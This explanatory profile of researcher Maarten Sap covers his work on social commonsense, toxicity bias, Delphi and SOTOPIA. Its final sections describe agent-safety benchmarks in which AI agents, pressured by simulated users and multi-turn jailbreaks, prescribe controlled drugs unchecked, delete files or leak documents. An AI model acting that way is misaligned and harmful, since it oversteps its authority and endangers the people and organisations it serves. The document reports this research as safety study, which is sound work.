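# Maarten Sap: career, research group and public positions on AI safety

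## Who is Maarten Sap, and how did he come to study the social side of language?

Maarten Sap is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who studies how language models handle social situations, social bias and harm. As of April 2026, he is an assistant professor in the university's Language Technologies Institute (LTI), with a courtesy appointment in its Human-Computer Interaction Institute. He also works part-time as a research scientist and AI safety lead at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The University of Minnesota's notice for a seminar talk on 10 April, *Enabling Human-centric and Culturally Aware Safety of AI Agents* (2026), lists all three posts.

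The dates below come mostly from Sap's CV, in a version from 2024.

| Years | Post or degree | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Bachelor's degree in communications and information systems | École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), Switzerland |
| from 2015 | Doctorate in computer science, under Yejin Choi and Noah Smith | University of Washington |
| 2018–2019 | Research intern | Ai2 |
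| 2019 | Research intern | Microsoft Research |
| 2021–2022 | Postdoctoral researcher | Ai2 |
| from 2022 | Assistant professor | Carnegie Mellon University, LTI |
| from 2022 | Visiting research scientist; by 2026, part-time research scientist and AI safety lead | Ai2 |

Sources differ on when Sap's doctorate ended. The page of Smith's research group, Noah's ARK, gives 2021, while Sap's CV gives 2015–2022 and lists a 2021 thesis, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models*.

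### The vocabulary of the field

Sap works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems that read, write or analyse human language, such as spam filters. Most of his recent work concerns language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "she blew out the candles on her birthday", a language model rates "cake" as a likely next word, and it can write a whole answer by repeating that step.

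Two ideas from psychology recur in his research. Social commonsense is everyday knowledge of why people act, how they feel about it and how others will react. An example is knowing that someone who spills coffee on a stranger will probably be embarrassed and apologise. Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. If Tom moves Ana's keys while she is out of the room, an onlooker with theory of mind expects Ana to look for them where they were before.

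Toxic language is text that people judge rude, hateful or harmful. The judgment varies with reader and context, since an insult may be abusive from a stranger but a joke between old friends. To train a system to detect toxic language, researchers usually need annotators, people recruited to label text, for instance by marking each of a hundred tweets as offensive or not. To compare systems, they need a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand multiple-choice questions about social situations, scored by the share a system gets right.

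### First research at the University of Pennsylvania

Sap's earliest papers came out of the World Well-Being Project, a group of psychologists and computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who estimated people's health, mood and personality from what they wrote online. Sap's CV lists twelve papers with the group between 2014 and 2017, all co-written with the computer scientist H. Andrew Schwartz. Other regular co-authors were the computer scientist Lyle Ungar and Johannes Eichstaedt, then a doctoral student in psychology. Their subjects included signs of depression in Facebook posts, the relationship between tweets and enrolment in health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, and how much people's language focuses on the past, the present or the future.

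His exact job there is unclear. His CV lists no post at Pennsylvania, and a conference paper from October 2014 places him in the Department of Psychology without giving a title. So he was in the department between his degree in Lausanne and his doctorate, presumably in a junior research role. Several of the papers appeared after he had started his doctorate in Seattle.

### Word lists that predict age and gender

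Sap is first author on only one of the twelve papers, *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media* (Sap, Park and colleagues, October 2014). It addresses a practical problem for researchers who were using social media to track illness and mood on a huge scale. They rarely knew the age or gender of the people posting, and both can distort a result. For example, a word that seems to be linked to heart trouble may simply be one that older people use.

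Computer scientists already had models that could guess age and gender from text. Psychologists mostly used something simpler, lists of words that other psychologists had compiled by hand. The best known of these, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, collected 1,136 citations in 2013 alone. On their conference poster Sap and colleagues gave their goal as a tool that matched modern NLP for accuracy and the psychologists' lists for ease of use. Their solution was to publish the model itself as a list, in which each word carries a number, its weight. To predict someone's age, one takes each listed word, multiplies its weight by the share of the person's words that it makes up, adds the results and then adds a constant:

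predicted age = constant + sum over all listed words of (weight × times the person used the word ÷ total words the person wrote)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is 23 and the list has three words: "daughter" with a weight of 600, "mortgage" with 2,000 and "homework" with −500. One user has written 1,000 words, including "daughter" ten times, "mortgage" once and "homework" twice. The shares are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.002, so the three words contribute +6, +2 and −1, and the prediction is 30. Another user, also with 1,000 words, wrote "homework" ten times and never used the other two, so the prediction is 23 − 5 = 18. For gender, a sum of zero or above means female, and a sum below zero means male.

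The researchers calculated the real weights using text from people whose age and gender they knew. Their main source was 75,394 Facebook users who had agreed to share their status updates, more than 300 million words, through the MyPersonality application. Each user had written at least 1,000 words, gave English as a primary language and was under 65. The team added bloggers, with age and gender labels, and Twitter users, with gender labels only. For age they used ridge regression, which finds weights that fit the known ages but penalises large weights, so that the model relies less on quirks of the sample. For gender they used a support vector classifier, which finds the best dividing line between two groups, with a penalty that shortens the list by setting many weights to exactly zero.

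Both methods fit all the weights together, which matters because related words often appear together. Someone who writes "hair" a lot is also likely to write "brushing", "style" and "cut", so a method that weighed each word separately would count much the same evidence four times. The simple format only lets a word push the estimate steadily up or steadily down, which doesn't suit a word like "fiance", whose use peaks among people in their twenties.

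The team tested the lists on people whose writing had not been used to set the weights. The table gives the results for the versions they released. The scores in brackets come from guessing the same answer for everyone, either the average age of the training sample or "female".

| Test group | Average error in age | Gender correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random Facebook users | 3.42 years (6.14) | 91.9% (61.7%) |
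| Facebook users spread evenly over ages 13 to 60 | 7.06 years (11.62) | 91.0% (50.0%) |
| Bloggers | 3.76 years (6.11) | 82.0% (50.8%) |
| Twitter users | no age data | 90.0% (51.8%) |

On the random Facebook users, predicted and actual age correlated at 0.831, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These were good results for 2014. Earlier systems that predicted Twitter users' gender from their tweets were between 75.5% and 87% accurate, although one that also used their profiles reached 92%.

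The weak spots are more instructive than the headline accuracy, I think most readers would agree, for anyone planning to use such a list.

Age estimates for bloggers from a list built on Facebook alone were off by 5.76 years on average, barely better than giving everyone the same age. Including bloggers in the training data reduced the error to 3.76 years. The lists also need a lot of text. The average Facebook user in the study had posted 205 messages. Accuracy for gender was 90.1% with 100 messages per person, 79.6% with 20 and 63.5% with five. With a single message it was 55.4%, worse than calling everyone female.

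It is also unclear what such a list measures. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (2014), another team had thousands of players of an online game guess the age and gender of Twitter users from their tweets. More than 10% of the users did not write in the way the players associated with their sex, and the players often thought older users were younger than they were. The researchers argued for treating age and gender as social variables that depend partly on how people present themselves, rather than as fixed biological facts. A word list with a male side and a female side cannot represent this. It can still correct a survey of a large population, where individual errors partly cancel out, but it is much less reliable for judging one person, as in personalised marketing, one of the uses that Sap and colleagues proposed.

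### Tweets and heart disease

The group's best-known study from these years examined whole counties instead of individuals. Eichstaedt led it, and Sap was tenth of fourteen authors, so it reflects the setting in which he trained more than his own ideas. The study tested whether the language of a county's tweets correlates with its death rate from atherosclerotic heart disease, the kind caused by narrowed arteries.

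The researchers assigned 148 million public tweets from 2009 and 2010 to counties by the location in each user's profile. According to Penn Today's *Twitter can predict rates of heart disease* (2015), the data covered 1,347 counties, home to more than 88% of the US population. The researchers counted words from lists for emotions and attitudes such as anger, hate and boredom, and compared the counts with death rates from heart disease. Counties with more hostile and disengaged language had higher death rates, and most of the correlations remained after adjusting for income and education. The researchers also trained a model on the Twitter language of some counties to predict death rates in the others. *Psychological Language on Twitter Predicts County-Level Heart Disease Mortality* (2015) reports that this model did significantly better than one that combined ten standard risk factors, including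 smoking, diabetes, hypertension and obesity.

Headlines followed about angry tweeting and weak hearts, but the study had not linked individuals' tweets to their own heart health. The researchers pointed out that Twitter users are mostly not the people dying of heart disease. "Twitter is a canary for a community," Eichstaedt told Penn Today. The researchers suggested that tweets reflect the economic, physical and psychological conditions that everyone in a county shares.

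Three years later two researchers at the University of Groningen, Nick Brown and James Coyne, attacked the study. Brock (2018) sets out their case in *Are tweets a goldmine for psychologists or just a lot of noise?* They argued that Twitter users are not representative of the population, that a few prolific users can dominate the data in a small county, and that words change meaning with context. Doctors also rarely confirm a cause of death by autopsy, so some of the variation in heart-disease deaths comes from how counties fill in their records. Brown added that a county's current rate of heart disease predicts its future rate better than any tweets do.

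Brown and Coyne (2018) made their strongest point in *Does Twitter language reliably predict heart disease?* by rerunning the analysis on the original data with suicide as the outcome. If tweets capture a community's psychological state, they should predict suicide at least as well as heart disease. Instead, the associations reversed, with negative language linked to fewer suicides and positive language to more.

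Eichstaedt's team replied with a larger and more recent set of tweets, on which their model again beat one built on traditional demographic measures. They explained the suicide result by pointing out that suicide rates are higher in rural counties and at high altitude. Once they controlled for both, the link with Twitter language disappeared. A survey measure of "mentally unhealthy days", which Eichstaedt considers a better gauge of a community's mental health, correlated with the tweets in the expected direction. In PeerJ's *Review History* for the critique, a reviewer sided largely with the original study and noted that Brown and Coyne had not tested their suicide result on held-out counties. Brown and Coyne softened their title, which had begun "No Evidence" in the preprint, into a question, but they still found no good evidence that bulk analysis of tweets adds anything useful to the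 understanding of where people die of heart disease.

Eichstaedt's side has the stronger case on prediction, since the result held on new data, although the same team ran that test. The critics have a point about what the result means. If accounting for altitude and rural population can make one correlation between tweets and deaths disappear, every such correlation needs the same scrutiny. Eichstaedt conceded to Brock that his team did not yet know whether the tweets reflect something specific to heart disease or only some factor behind many illnesses. The method has stayed in use. *Predicting U.S. county opioid poisoning mortality from multi-modal social media* applied it to 1.5 billion tweets and again found that language predicted deaths better than the usual social and health measures.

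By the time of the dispute, Sap had been in Seattle for more than two years. The Pennsylvania papers had used words to infer who was writing and where they lived. In his doctoral work, he turned to what people mean and feel, which word counts mostly miss.

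## What did he work on at the University of Washington and Ai2?

From 2015 to 2022, first as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and then as a postdoctoral researcher at Ai2, Sap worked on giving language systems social commonsense. He also studied bias and toxicity, both in text generated by language models and in tools for detecting abuse. His two supervisors were Yejin Choi, who co-wrote almost all the work described below, and Noah Smith, who co-wrote the main papers on toxicity.

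### A graph of everyday causes and effects

Writers rarely spell out social common sense because every reader already has it. Systems that learn only from text therefore see little of it, so Sap and his colleagues asked people for it directly. In 2018 he and Hannah Rashkin, also at the University of Washington, were joint first authors of Event2Mind, a collection of the likely intentions behind everyday events and the likely reactions to them. ATOMIC, with Sap as first author and Ronan Le Bras of Ai2 as second, extended this to nine types of inference.

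ATOMIC is a graph of if-then statements. Each one links an event to a probable cause, a probable effect or a description of the person who acted. For the event "X pays Y a compliment", Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018), in *ATOMIC*, give these entries:

| Type of inference | Entry |
|---|---|
| Why X did it | X wanted to be nice |
| How X feels afterwards | good |
| How Y feels afterwards | flattered |
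| What X wants to do next | chat with Y |
| What Y wants to do next | return the compliment |
| What happens to Y | Y smiles |
| How people would describe X | flattering, caring |

The other two types cover what X must do beforehand and what happens to X as a result. For example, if X makes Y's coffee, X first needs to put coffee in the filter and afterwards gets thanked.

The team took 24,313 events from stories, books and lists of idioms, and paid crowdworkers to write down what they would infer from them, which produced 877,108 statements. Other workers checked a random sample and accepted 86.2%. The team also trained neural networks on these statements and used them to generate ten inferences of each type about events that were not in the training data. Workers accepted only 47.9% of the best network's inferences.

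*COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), published the following year, did better. Antoine Bosselut led the work, with Rashkin as second author and Sap as third. The researchers started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model already trained on a large collection of books. They gave it an event and a type of inference, such as "X goes to the mall" and X's intention, and trained it to produce the rest of the entry, "to buy clothes". After 710,000 such examples, it could write entries for new events. Workers accepted 77.5% of its answers when it gave one per question, not far below the 86.2% for entries written by people. With ten answers per question, the fair comparison with the earlier networks, the figure was 56.5%. A copy of the model that hadn't been trained on the books reached 49.5%, so most of the improvement came from that training. About nine in ten of the phrases COMET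 produced were already in its training data, so it was mostly applying existing phrases to new events.

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) also used the graph's events to build *SocialIQA*, a test of 37,588 multiple-choice questions, with Sap and Rashkin again as joint first authors. Workers expanded an event into a short scene, such as Alex spilling food all over the floor. They then wrote a question, such as "What will Alex want to do next?", and supplied correct answers ("mop up"). Wrong answers were harder to collect because people who invent them tend to give clues, such as a more negative tone, that a model can exploit without understanding the scene. So the team collected some of the wrong answers by asking other workers a different question about the same scene. Asked what Alex needed to do before the spill, a worker might write "get ready to eat", which has the right tone but makes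 no sense as Alex's next step.

People got 84.4% of a sample of the test questions right. The best model, BERT-large, got 64.5% after training on 33,000 similar questions, and guessing would give 33.3%. The precaution with wrong answers only partly worked. When the researchers hid both the scene and the question, BERT-large still picked the right answer 45.5% of the time on a separate set of questions, so some of its score did not come from social reasoning. BERT-large dates from 2018 and has 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its result reflects the state of the field in 2019 and is no guide to current systems. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) used the test again on much larger models.

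Sap also co-authored Sounding Board, the university's social chatbot, with seven others. It won Amazon's first Alexa Prize in 2017, according to his CV.

### Racial bias in hate-speech detection

Sap's second line of work began with a fault in tools that detect online abuse. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's parent company Alphabet, rated "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% likely to be toxic and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. The first sentence is harmless to speakers of African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for the source of such errors in the labels that annotators give to training data. Sap was first author, and Saadia Gabriel, who became a regular collaborator, was third.

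The team examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train detectors. Annotators had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the first collection into hate speech, offensive and neither, and about 100,000 in the second into hateful, abusive, spam and none of these. The team used a dialect model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in AAE. That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and about 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. The correlations with the more serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful".

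These correlations alone don't prove that annotators were biased. The first collection began with a search for terms from a hate-speech database, and that search probably also caught words that Black speakers have reclaimed. But a classifier will learn the pattern whatever its cause.

In an invented example, annotators label 100 harmless tweets that contain "finna", an AAE word for "about to", and 100 harmless tweets that contain "about to". They wrongly mark 60 of the first group and 10 of the second as offensive. A simple classifier based only on these words then estimates a 60% chance that a tweet with "finna" is offensive and a 10% chance for one with "about to". If it flags everything above 50%, it will flag every future tweet with "finna", including "I'm finna make dinner", and none with "about to". Its error rates on harmless tweets would be 100% and zero, compared with the annotators'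 60% and 10%.

The team's real classifiers weighed many words together, but the pattern was similar. The classifier trained on the first collection flagged as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English. The one trained on the second collection wrongly flagged 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. It also labelled as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of such AAE tweets.

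None of this showed in the overall accuracy. The first classifier agreed with the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets, compared with 87.5% of White-aligned ones. For that accuracy to be consistent with the 46.3% error rate, annotators must have labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive. A system could therefore flag nearly every AAE tweet and still look accurate. The 46.3% is based only on the remaining tweets, which make up at most 13% of the AAE test data.

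Running the classifiers on other tweets provided more support. In a collection of 56 million, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for White-aligned ones. In tweets from people who had reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Reading these gaps as bias requires assuming that the average tweet is equally toxic across dialects. Sap and colleagues say they make this assumption and that testing it would take deep knowledge of each community's norms.

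They then tried to change the labels by drawing raters' attention to dialect or race. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What annotators considered | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the annotator |
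|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly changed the average rating on the first question, but only race did so on the second. The experiment shows that context changes people's labels, but not which labels are right. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The main finding has independent support from *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), in which Thomas Davidson and two colleagues also found racial bias in such datasets. Davidson had led the work on the first tweet collection.

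### Whose judgment of toxicity?

If labels depend on what annotators know about the author, they may also depend on the annotators themselves. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two studies. Sap was again first author, followed by Swabha Swayamdipta, a friend from his Seattle years and a frequent co-author. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, six people per post, which is closer to how researchers normally build a dataset.

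Annotators' beliefs were most strongly related to their ratings of anti-Black posts. The higher they scored on a questionnaire that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more racist (0.53). The effects were far smaller for harmless AAE posts. In the first study, the same questionnaire correlated with ratings of racism at only 0.09, explaining less than 1% of the variation. Political leaning had a clearer effect in the second study, where conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white annotators did not differ in how they rated AAE, so a more diverse pool of annotators might not have prevented the bias in the 2019 datasets.

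The team also compared Perspective's scores with these ratings. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on the racism questionnaire (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part a pilot.

Perspective's faults matter because researchers had come to rely on it to judge language models as well. The best-known case is one of Sap's own projects, *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). Sam Gehman, a master's student whom Sap advised, was first author and Sap third. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, spread evenly from harmless to highly toxic by Perspective's scores, and cut each in half. They had a language model continue each first half 25 times, then counted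 how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective.

| Model | After a harmless opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 50% | 87% |

About half of the harmless openings led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. The team tested several remedies on GPT-2. Banning a list of rude words lowered the rate only from 48% to 43%, because much toxic text contains none of them. Further training on non-toxic text lowered it to 23%. A method that steers the model while it writes lowered it to 17%, but the method was so slow that the researchers generated only ten continuations per opening, which by itself reduces the chance of finding a toxic one.

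These models only continued text and had none of the later training that teaches chatbots to refuse, so the percentages are now out of date. The method spread to later work such as *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a much larger Google model and used the same prompts and scorer. Such work inherited the method's weakness, which is that a model can score better by avoiding AAE. Gehman and colleagues acknowledged Perspective's bias against minorities, and Sap soon co-wrote *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021).

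### From a score to an explanation

Sap's alternative to a single toxicity score was a system that states what a remark implies, and about whom. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) proposed a form with seven fields. A mild example from the paper is the sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". The target and implied statement below come from the paper, and the other answers are illustrative.

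| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | Yes |
| Did the author mean to offend? | Probably not |
| Is it lewd? | No |
| Does it concern a group or only an individual? | A group |
| Which group? | Women |
| What does it imply? | Women are less qualified |
| Does the author seem to belong to that group? | No |

Crowdworkers filled in the form for 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites, with three workers for each post. They named more than 1,400 groups. Because 82% of the workers were white and 4% were Black, the dataset may well carry the kind of bias that Sap had just documented, and Sap and his colleagues warned users of this.

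Models based on GPT and GPT-2 predicted the yes-or-no fields fairly well. On offensiveness, the GPT-2 version scored 78.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models failed more often on the implied statement. They could usually state the stereotype if the post used nearly the same words. Otherwise they tended to produce a common prejudice about the group, regardless of what the post implied.

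Sap's two lines of research joined here. A reader needs the same kind of unstated knowledge to work out what the remark about standards implies as ATOMIC records about compliments, and both projects collected it as short phrases in people's own words. Sap's doctoral thesis, *Positive AI with Social Commonsense Models* (2021), connects the two with the example of a shop owner who turns on the security cameras. Readers infer that the owner is worried and wants to protect the shop. If the owner does it because someone in a headscarf has walked in, they also recognise a stereotype.

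The thesis has one part on each line of research. The first covers ATOMIC and PowerTransformer, a system that rewrites sentences to change how much power and initiative a character seems to have. Sap and Xinyao Ma were joint first authors on the PowerTransformer paper, and they used the system to give female characters in film scripts more initiative. The second part covers Social Bias Frames and the 2019 study of racial bias. The thesis won the William Chan Memorial Dissertation Award in 2021.

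### Delphi and its critics

As a postdoctoral researcher, Sap joined Mosaic, the Ai2 commonsense reasoning team led by Choi. The team's most controversial product in that period was Delphi, a model that gave moral verdicts on any situation a user typed in. Sap was thirteenth of fifteen authors, alongside Le Bras and Gabriel, so Delphi reflects the team's work more than his own.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues took Unicorn, a model Ai2 had trained to answer commonsense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a set of 1.7 million crowdworker judgments about everyday situations. The resulting model could take account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the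 time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. GPT-3 had not been trained on the Norm Bank, so the gap mainly shows how much that training helps a model predict similar judgments.

Ai2 put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public began testing its limits. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children and objected only at $15 billion. Users also easily got it to give racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes before asking a question. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the researchers themselves reported that Delphi struggled with unlawful acts and could accept being in a hurry as a reason to run a red light.

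Better training data might fix verdicts like these, but it would not answer an objection that Talat, Blix and colleagues raised in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Delphi's creators called it descriptive, a model of what people think is right rather than of what is right. The critics replied that even a perfectly representative set of opinions would only help to describe morality. They argued that a machine that answers "it's wrong" issues a judgment, and so creates and reinforces norms, whatever its makers intended.

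In a 2022 revision of the paper, Jiang and colleagues defended the project partly by arguing that AI systems already make decisions with moral weight, such as when they screen job applications, and that a system with no grasp of human norms will make them badly. They also drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that ethics must use people's considered judgments to correct theory and principles of justice to correct popular prejudice. On this account, Delphi supplied only people's judgments.

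That is a good case for the research, but it also supports much of the critics' point about the public demo. If principles of justice have to correct popular judgments, a model trained only on those judgments should not present its output as a verdict. "Most people we asked would call this wrong" would have been a more accurate reply than "it's wrong".

The demo had received more than four million queries by the time of the revision. A later version of the study, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with eighteen authors, including Sap. Its more cautious title omits the earlier question of whether machines can learn morality. Researchers have since turned to testing the moral competence of general-purpose language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on such tests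 from 2020 to 2025 and found that most still check whether a model agrees with people on carefully chosen scenarios, much as Delphi's creators did. They doubt that these tests can show whether a model reasons well enough to give moral advice or act on its own.

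## What does his group at Carnegie Mellon study, with whom and with what support?

Sap has led a research group at Carnegie Mellon since he joined in 2022. It continues to study the subjects of his doctorate. His earlier studies mostly had a model label a sentence or answer one question, but the group now often has models hold whole conversations, use real software and deal with several people at once.

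In spring 2026 the group had nine doctoral students, a pre-doctoral researcher at Ai2 and Sap's first postdoc, Vasudha Varadarajan, who joined in August 2025. Sap co-supervises five of the doctoral students.

| Doctoral student | Co-supervisor | Co-supervisor's institution |
|---|---|---|
| Karina Halevy | Mona Diab | Carnegie Mellon, LTI |
| Mingqian Zheng | Carolyn Rosé | Carnegie Mellon, LTI |
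| Kynnedy Smith | Motahhare Eslami | Carnegie Mellon, Human-Computer Interaction Institute |
| Dan Chechelnitsky | Chrysoula Zerva | Instituto Superior Técnico, Lisbon |
| Jocelyn Shen | Cynthia Breazeal | MIT |

The other four are Xuhui Zhou, Akhila Yerukola, Joel Mire and Jimin Mun. The first three led or co-led most of the studies below. By October 2025 the group was so full that Sap announced he would take no new doctoral students in the next application round.

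### Social reasoning, from quiz questions to role-play

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras, Daniel Fried and Choi gave GPT-3 two tests. One was SocialIQA, the multiple-choice test from Sap's doctoral years. GPT-3 got 55% right, more than 30 points below the human score. It often mixed up the people in a scene. In one question, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children, and the model has to choose what Tracy will want to do next. GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is Aubrey's likely plan.

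The other test, ToMi, consists of short stories, modelled on a classic experiment with children, in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room. GPT-3 correctly answered 90–100% of the questions about where the object really was or is, which require only memory. It scored at most 60% on questions about where the absent person will look, which require theory of mind. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%.

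The researchers concluded that making models bigger was probably not the best route to social intelligence, but their evidence was mixed. Large versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than small ones, yet the researchers also cited a score of 73% on SocialIQA for PaLM, a larger Google model from the same year. These results are dated, since Sap and other colleagues wrote a year later that models were starting to max out some tests of this kind.

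That remark comes from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which replaced the fixed questions with role-play. Two agents share a scene, and each receives a character and a private goal. They take turns speaking, gesturing or acting, up to a limit of 20 turns. A judge then scores each agent on seven dimensions. The researchers built 90 scenes and 40 characters with GPT-4's help and combined them into 450 tasks.

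In an invented episode, Mia wants to buy a friend's bicycle for $80 without letting him know that she has lost her job. He wants $100. She mentions the job to win sympathy, and they settle on $85. The table shows plausible scores for Mia beside GPT-4's averages in the original study.

| Dimension | Range | Mia | GPT-4's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0 to 10 | 7 | 7.62 |
| Believable behaviour | 0 to 10 | 9 | 9.28 |
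| Gaining new knowledge | 0 to 10 | 4 | 3.73 |
| Keeping secrets | −10 to 0 | −5 | −0.14 |
| Effect on the relationship | −5 to 5 | 2 | 1.94 |
| Following social rules and laws | −10 to 0 | 0 | −0.07 |
| Financial and material benefit | −5 to 5 | 1 | 0.81 |

*SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a follow-up on training such agents, states that the overall score is the average of the seven scores. Mia's scores add up to 18, so her average is 2.57. If she had kept her secret, they would have added up to 23, for an average of 3.29. GPT-4's average is 3.31. A perfect agent would get only 5.71, because two of the scales have a maximum of zero and two have a maximum of five. Even the worst possible leak lowers an agent's average by only 1.43 points, which it can win back by being charming and well informed, so the separate scores are more useful than the overall score.

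GPT-4 also served as the main judge. On 200 episodes that people also rated, GPT-4's scores for models had a correlation of 0.71 with the human ratings for reaching the goal, but only 0.22 for keeping secrets. Its scoring is therefore weakest on keeping secrets, one of the dimensions that matter most for safety.

The team also had people play the 20 hardest tasks. People scored 6.15 out of 10 on reaching their goals when paired with each other and 5.95 when paired with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 4.85 when paired with people. It used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, and negotiated poorly. For example, when its target price was $454, it sometimes opened by offering exactly $454. The experiment was small, with 60 conversations, and the researchers had picked the tasks because GPT-4 was likely to do badly on them.

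Other teams have since made SOTOPIA a standard training environment. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, report that GPT-4o scored 8.19 on reaching goals across the full set and 6.97 on the hard one. They trained a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to plan a strategy before each reply, and its score rose from 6.71 to 8.78 on the full set and reached 7.65 on the hard one. These results don't show that the small model negotiates better than people, because the judge and the conversation partner differ from those of 2023, and another language model's ratings steered the training. Human evaluators preferred the trained model's replies to those of the versions it was compared with. The big commercial models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

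### Agents that do harm

The group adapted SOTOPIA to study the damage AI agents can do when they have access to medical records or a company's files. This can be more serious than the embarrassment an agent with a social goal can cause its user.

*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents in conversations of several turns with simulated users. The agent had tools, such as a system for ordering prescriptions, but was not told the user's goal. Some users were honest, while others tried to trick the agent, for example into prescribing a controlled drug without checking their identity. The 132 scenarios cover seven areas, including healthcare, finance and education. GPT-4o played the users, and a language model also generated the tools' responses. GPT-4o then judged each conversation against a checklist of good and bad outcomes for that scenario and four general kinds of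 risk. A conversation counted as risky if it received even one bad mark.

Of more than 8,000 conversations with 12 models, 62% were risky. Rates for individual models ranged from 49% to 71%. Two reasoning models that the team tested separately had lower rates, 35% for DeepSeek's R1 and 47% for OpenAI's o1. The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

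The team also compared single messages with full conversations on GPT-4-turbo, using scenarios from three existing collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules. On two of the collections, the full conversations exposed more risks, up to three times as many. The researchers suspect that the model's makers had already trained it on those published prompts. If so, a model can pass a test that uses prompts it was trained on and still break its rules when a user persists over several messages.

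HAICosystem's obvious weakness is that language models play almost every role. Experts who checked 100 conversations agreed with 90% of the judge model's risk findings, and a rerun with Google's Gemini as user and judge gave similar trends, but the tools were still simulated.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents real tools. Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon colleague who works on coding agents, was a co-author. Each agent worked in a sealed-off computer with a command line, files, a web browser and private copies of workplace websites. Simulated colleagues and customers could message it, and some had bad intentions. The team wrote 80 tasks by hand and used GPT-4o to produce variations, for a total of 356 tasks.

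A script scored each task by checking the computer afterwards for actual damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 also scored it by reading the record of the agent's thoughts and actions, so it could catch failed attempts to do harm as well. The unsafe rates below cover only tasks in which the agent got far enough to encounter the danger. The last column gives the share of tasks in which it got stuck before that.

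| Model | Unsafe, by GPT-4.1 | Unsafe, by script | Got stuck first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

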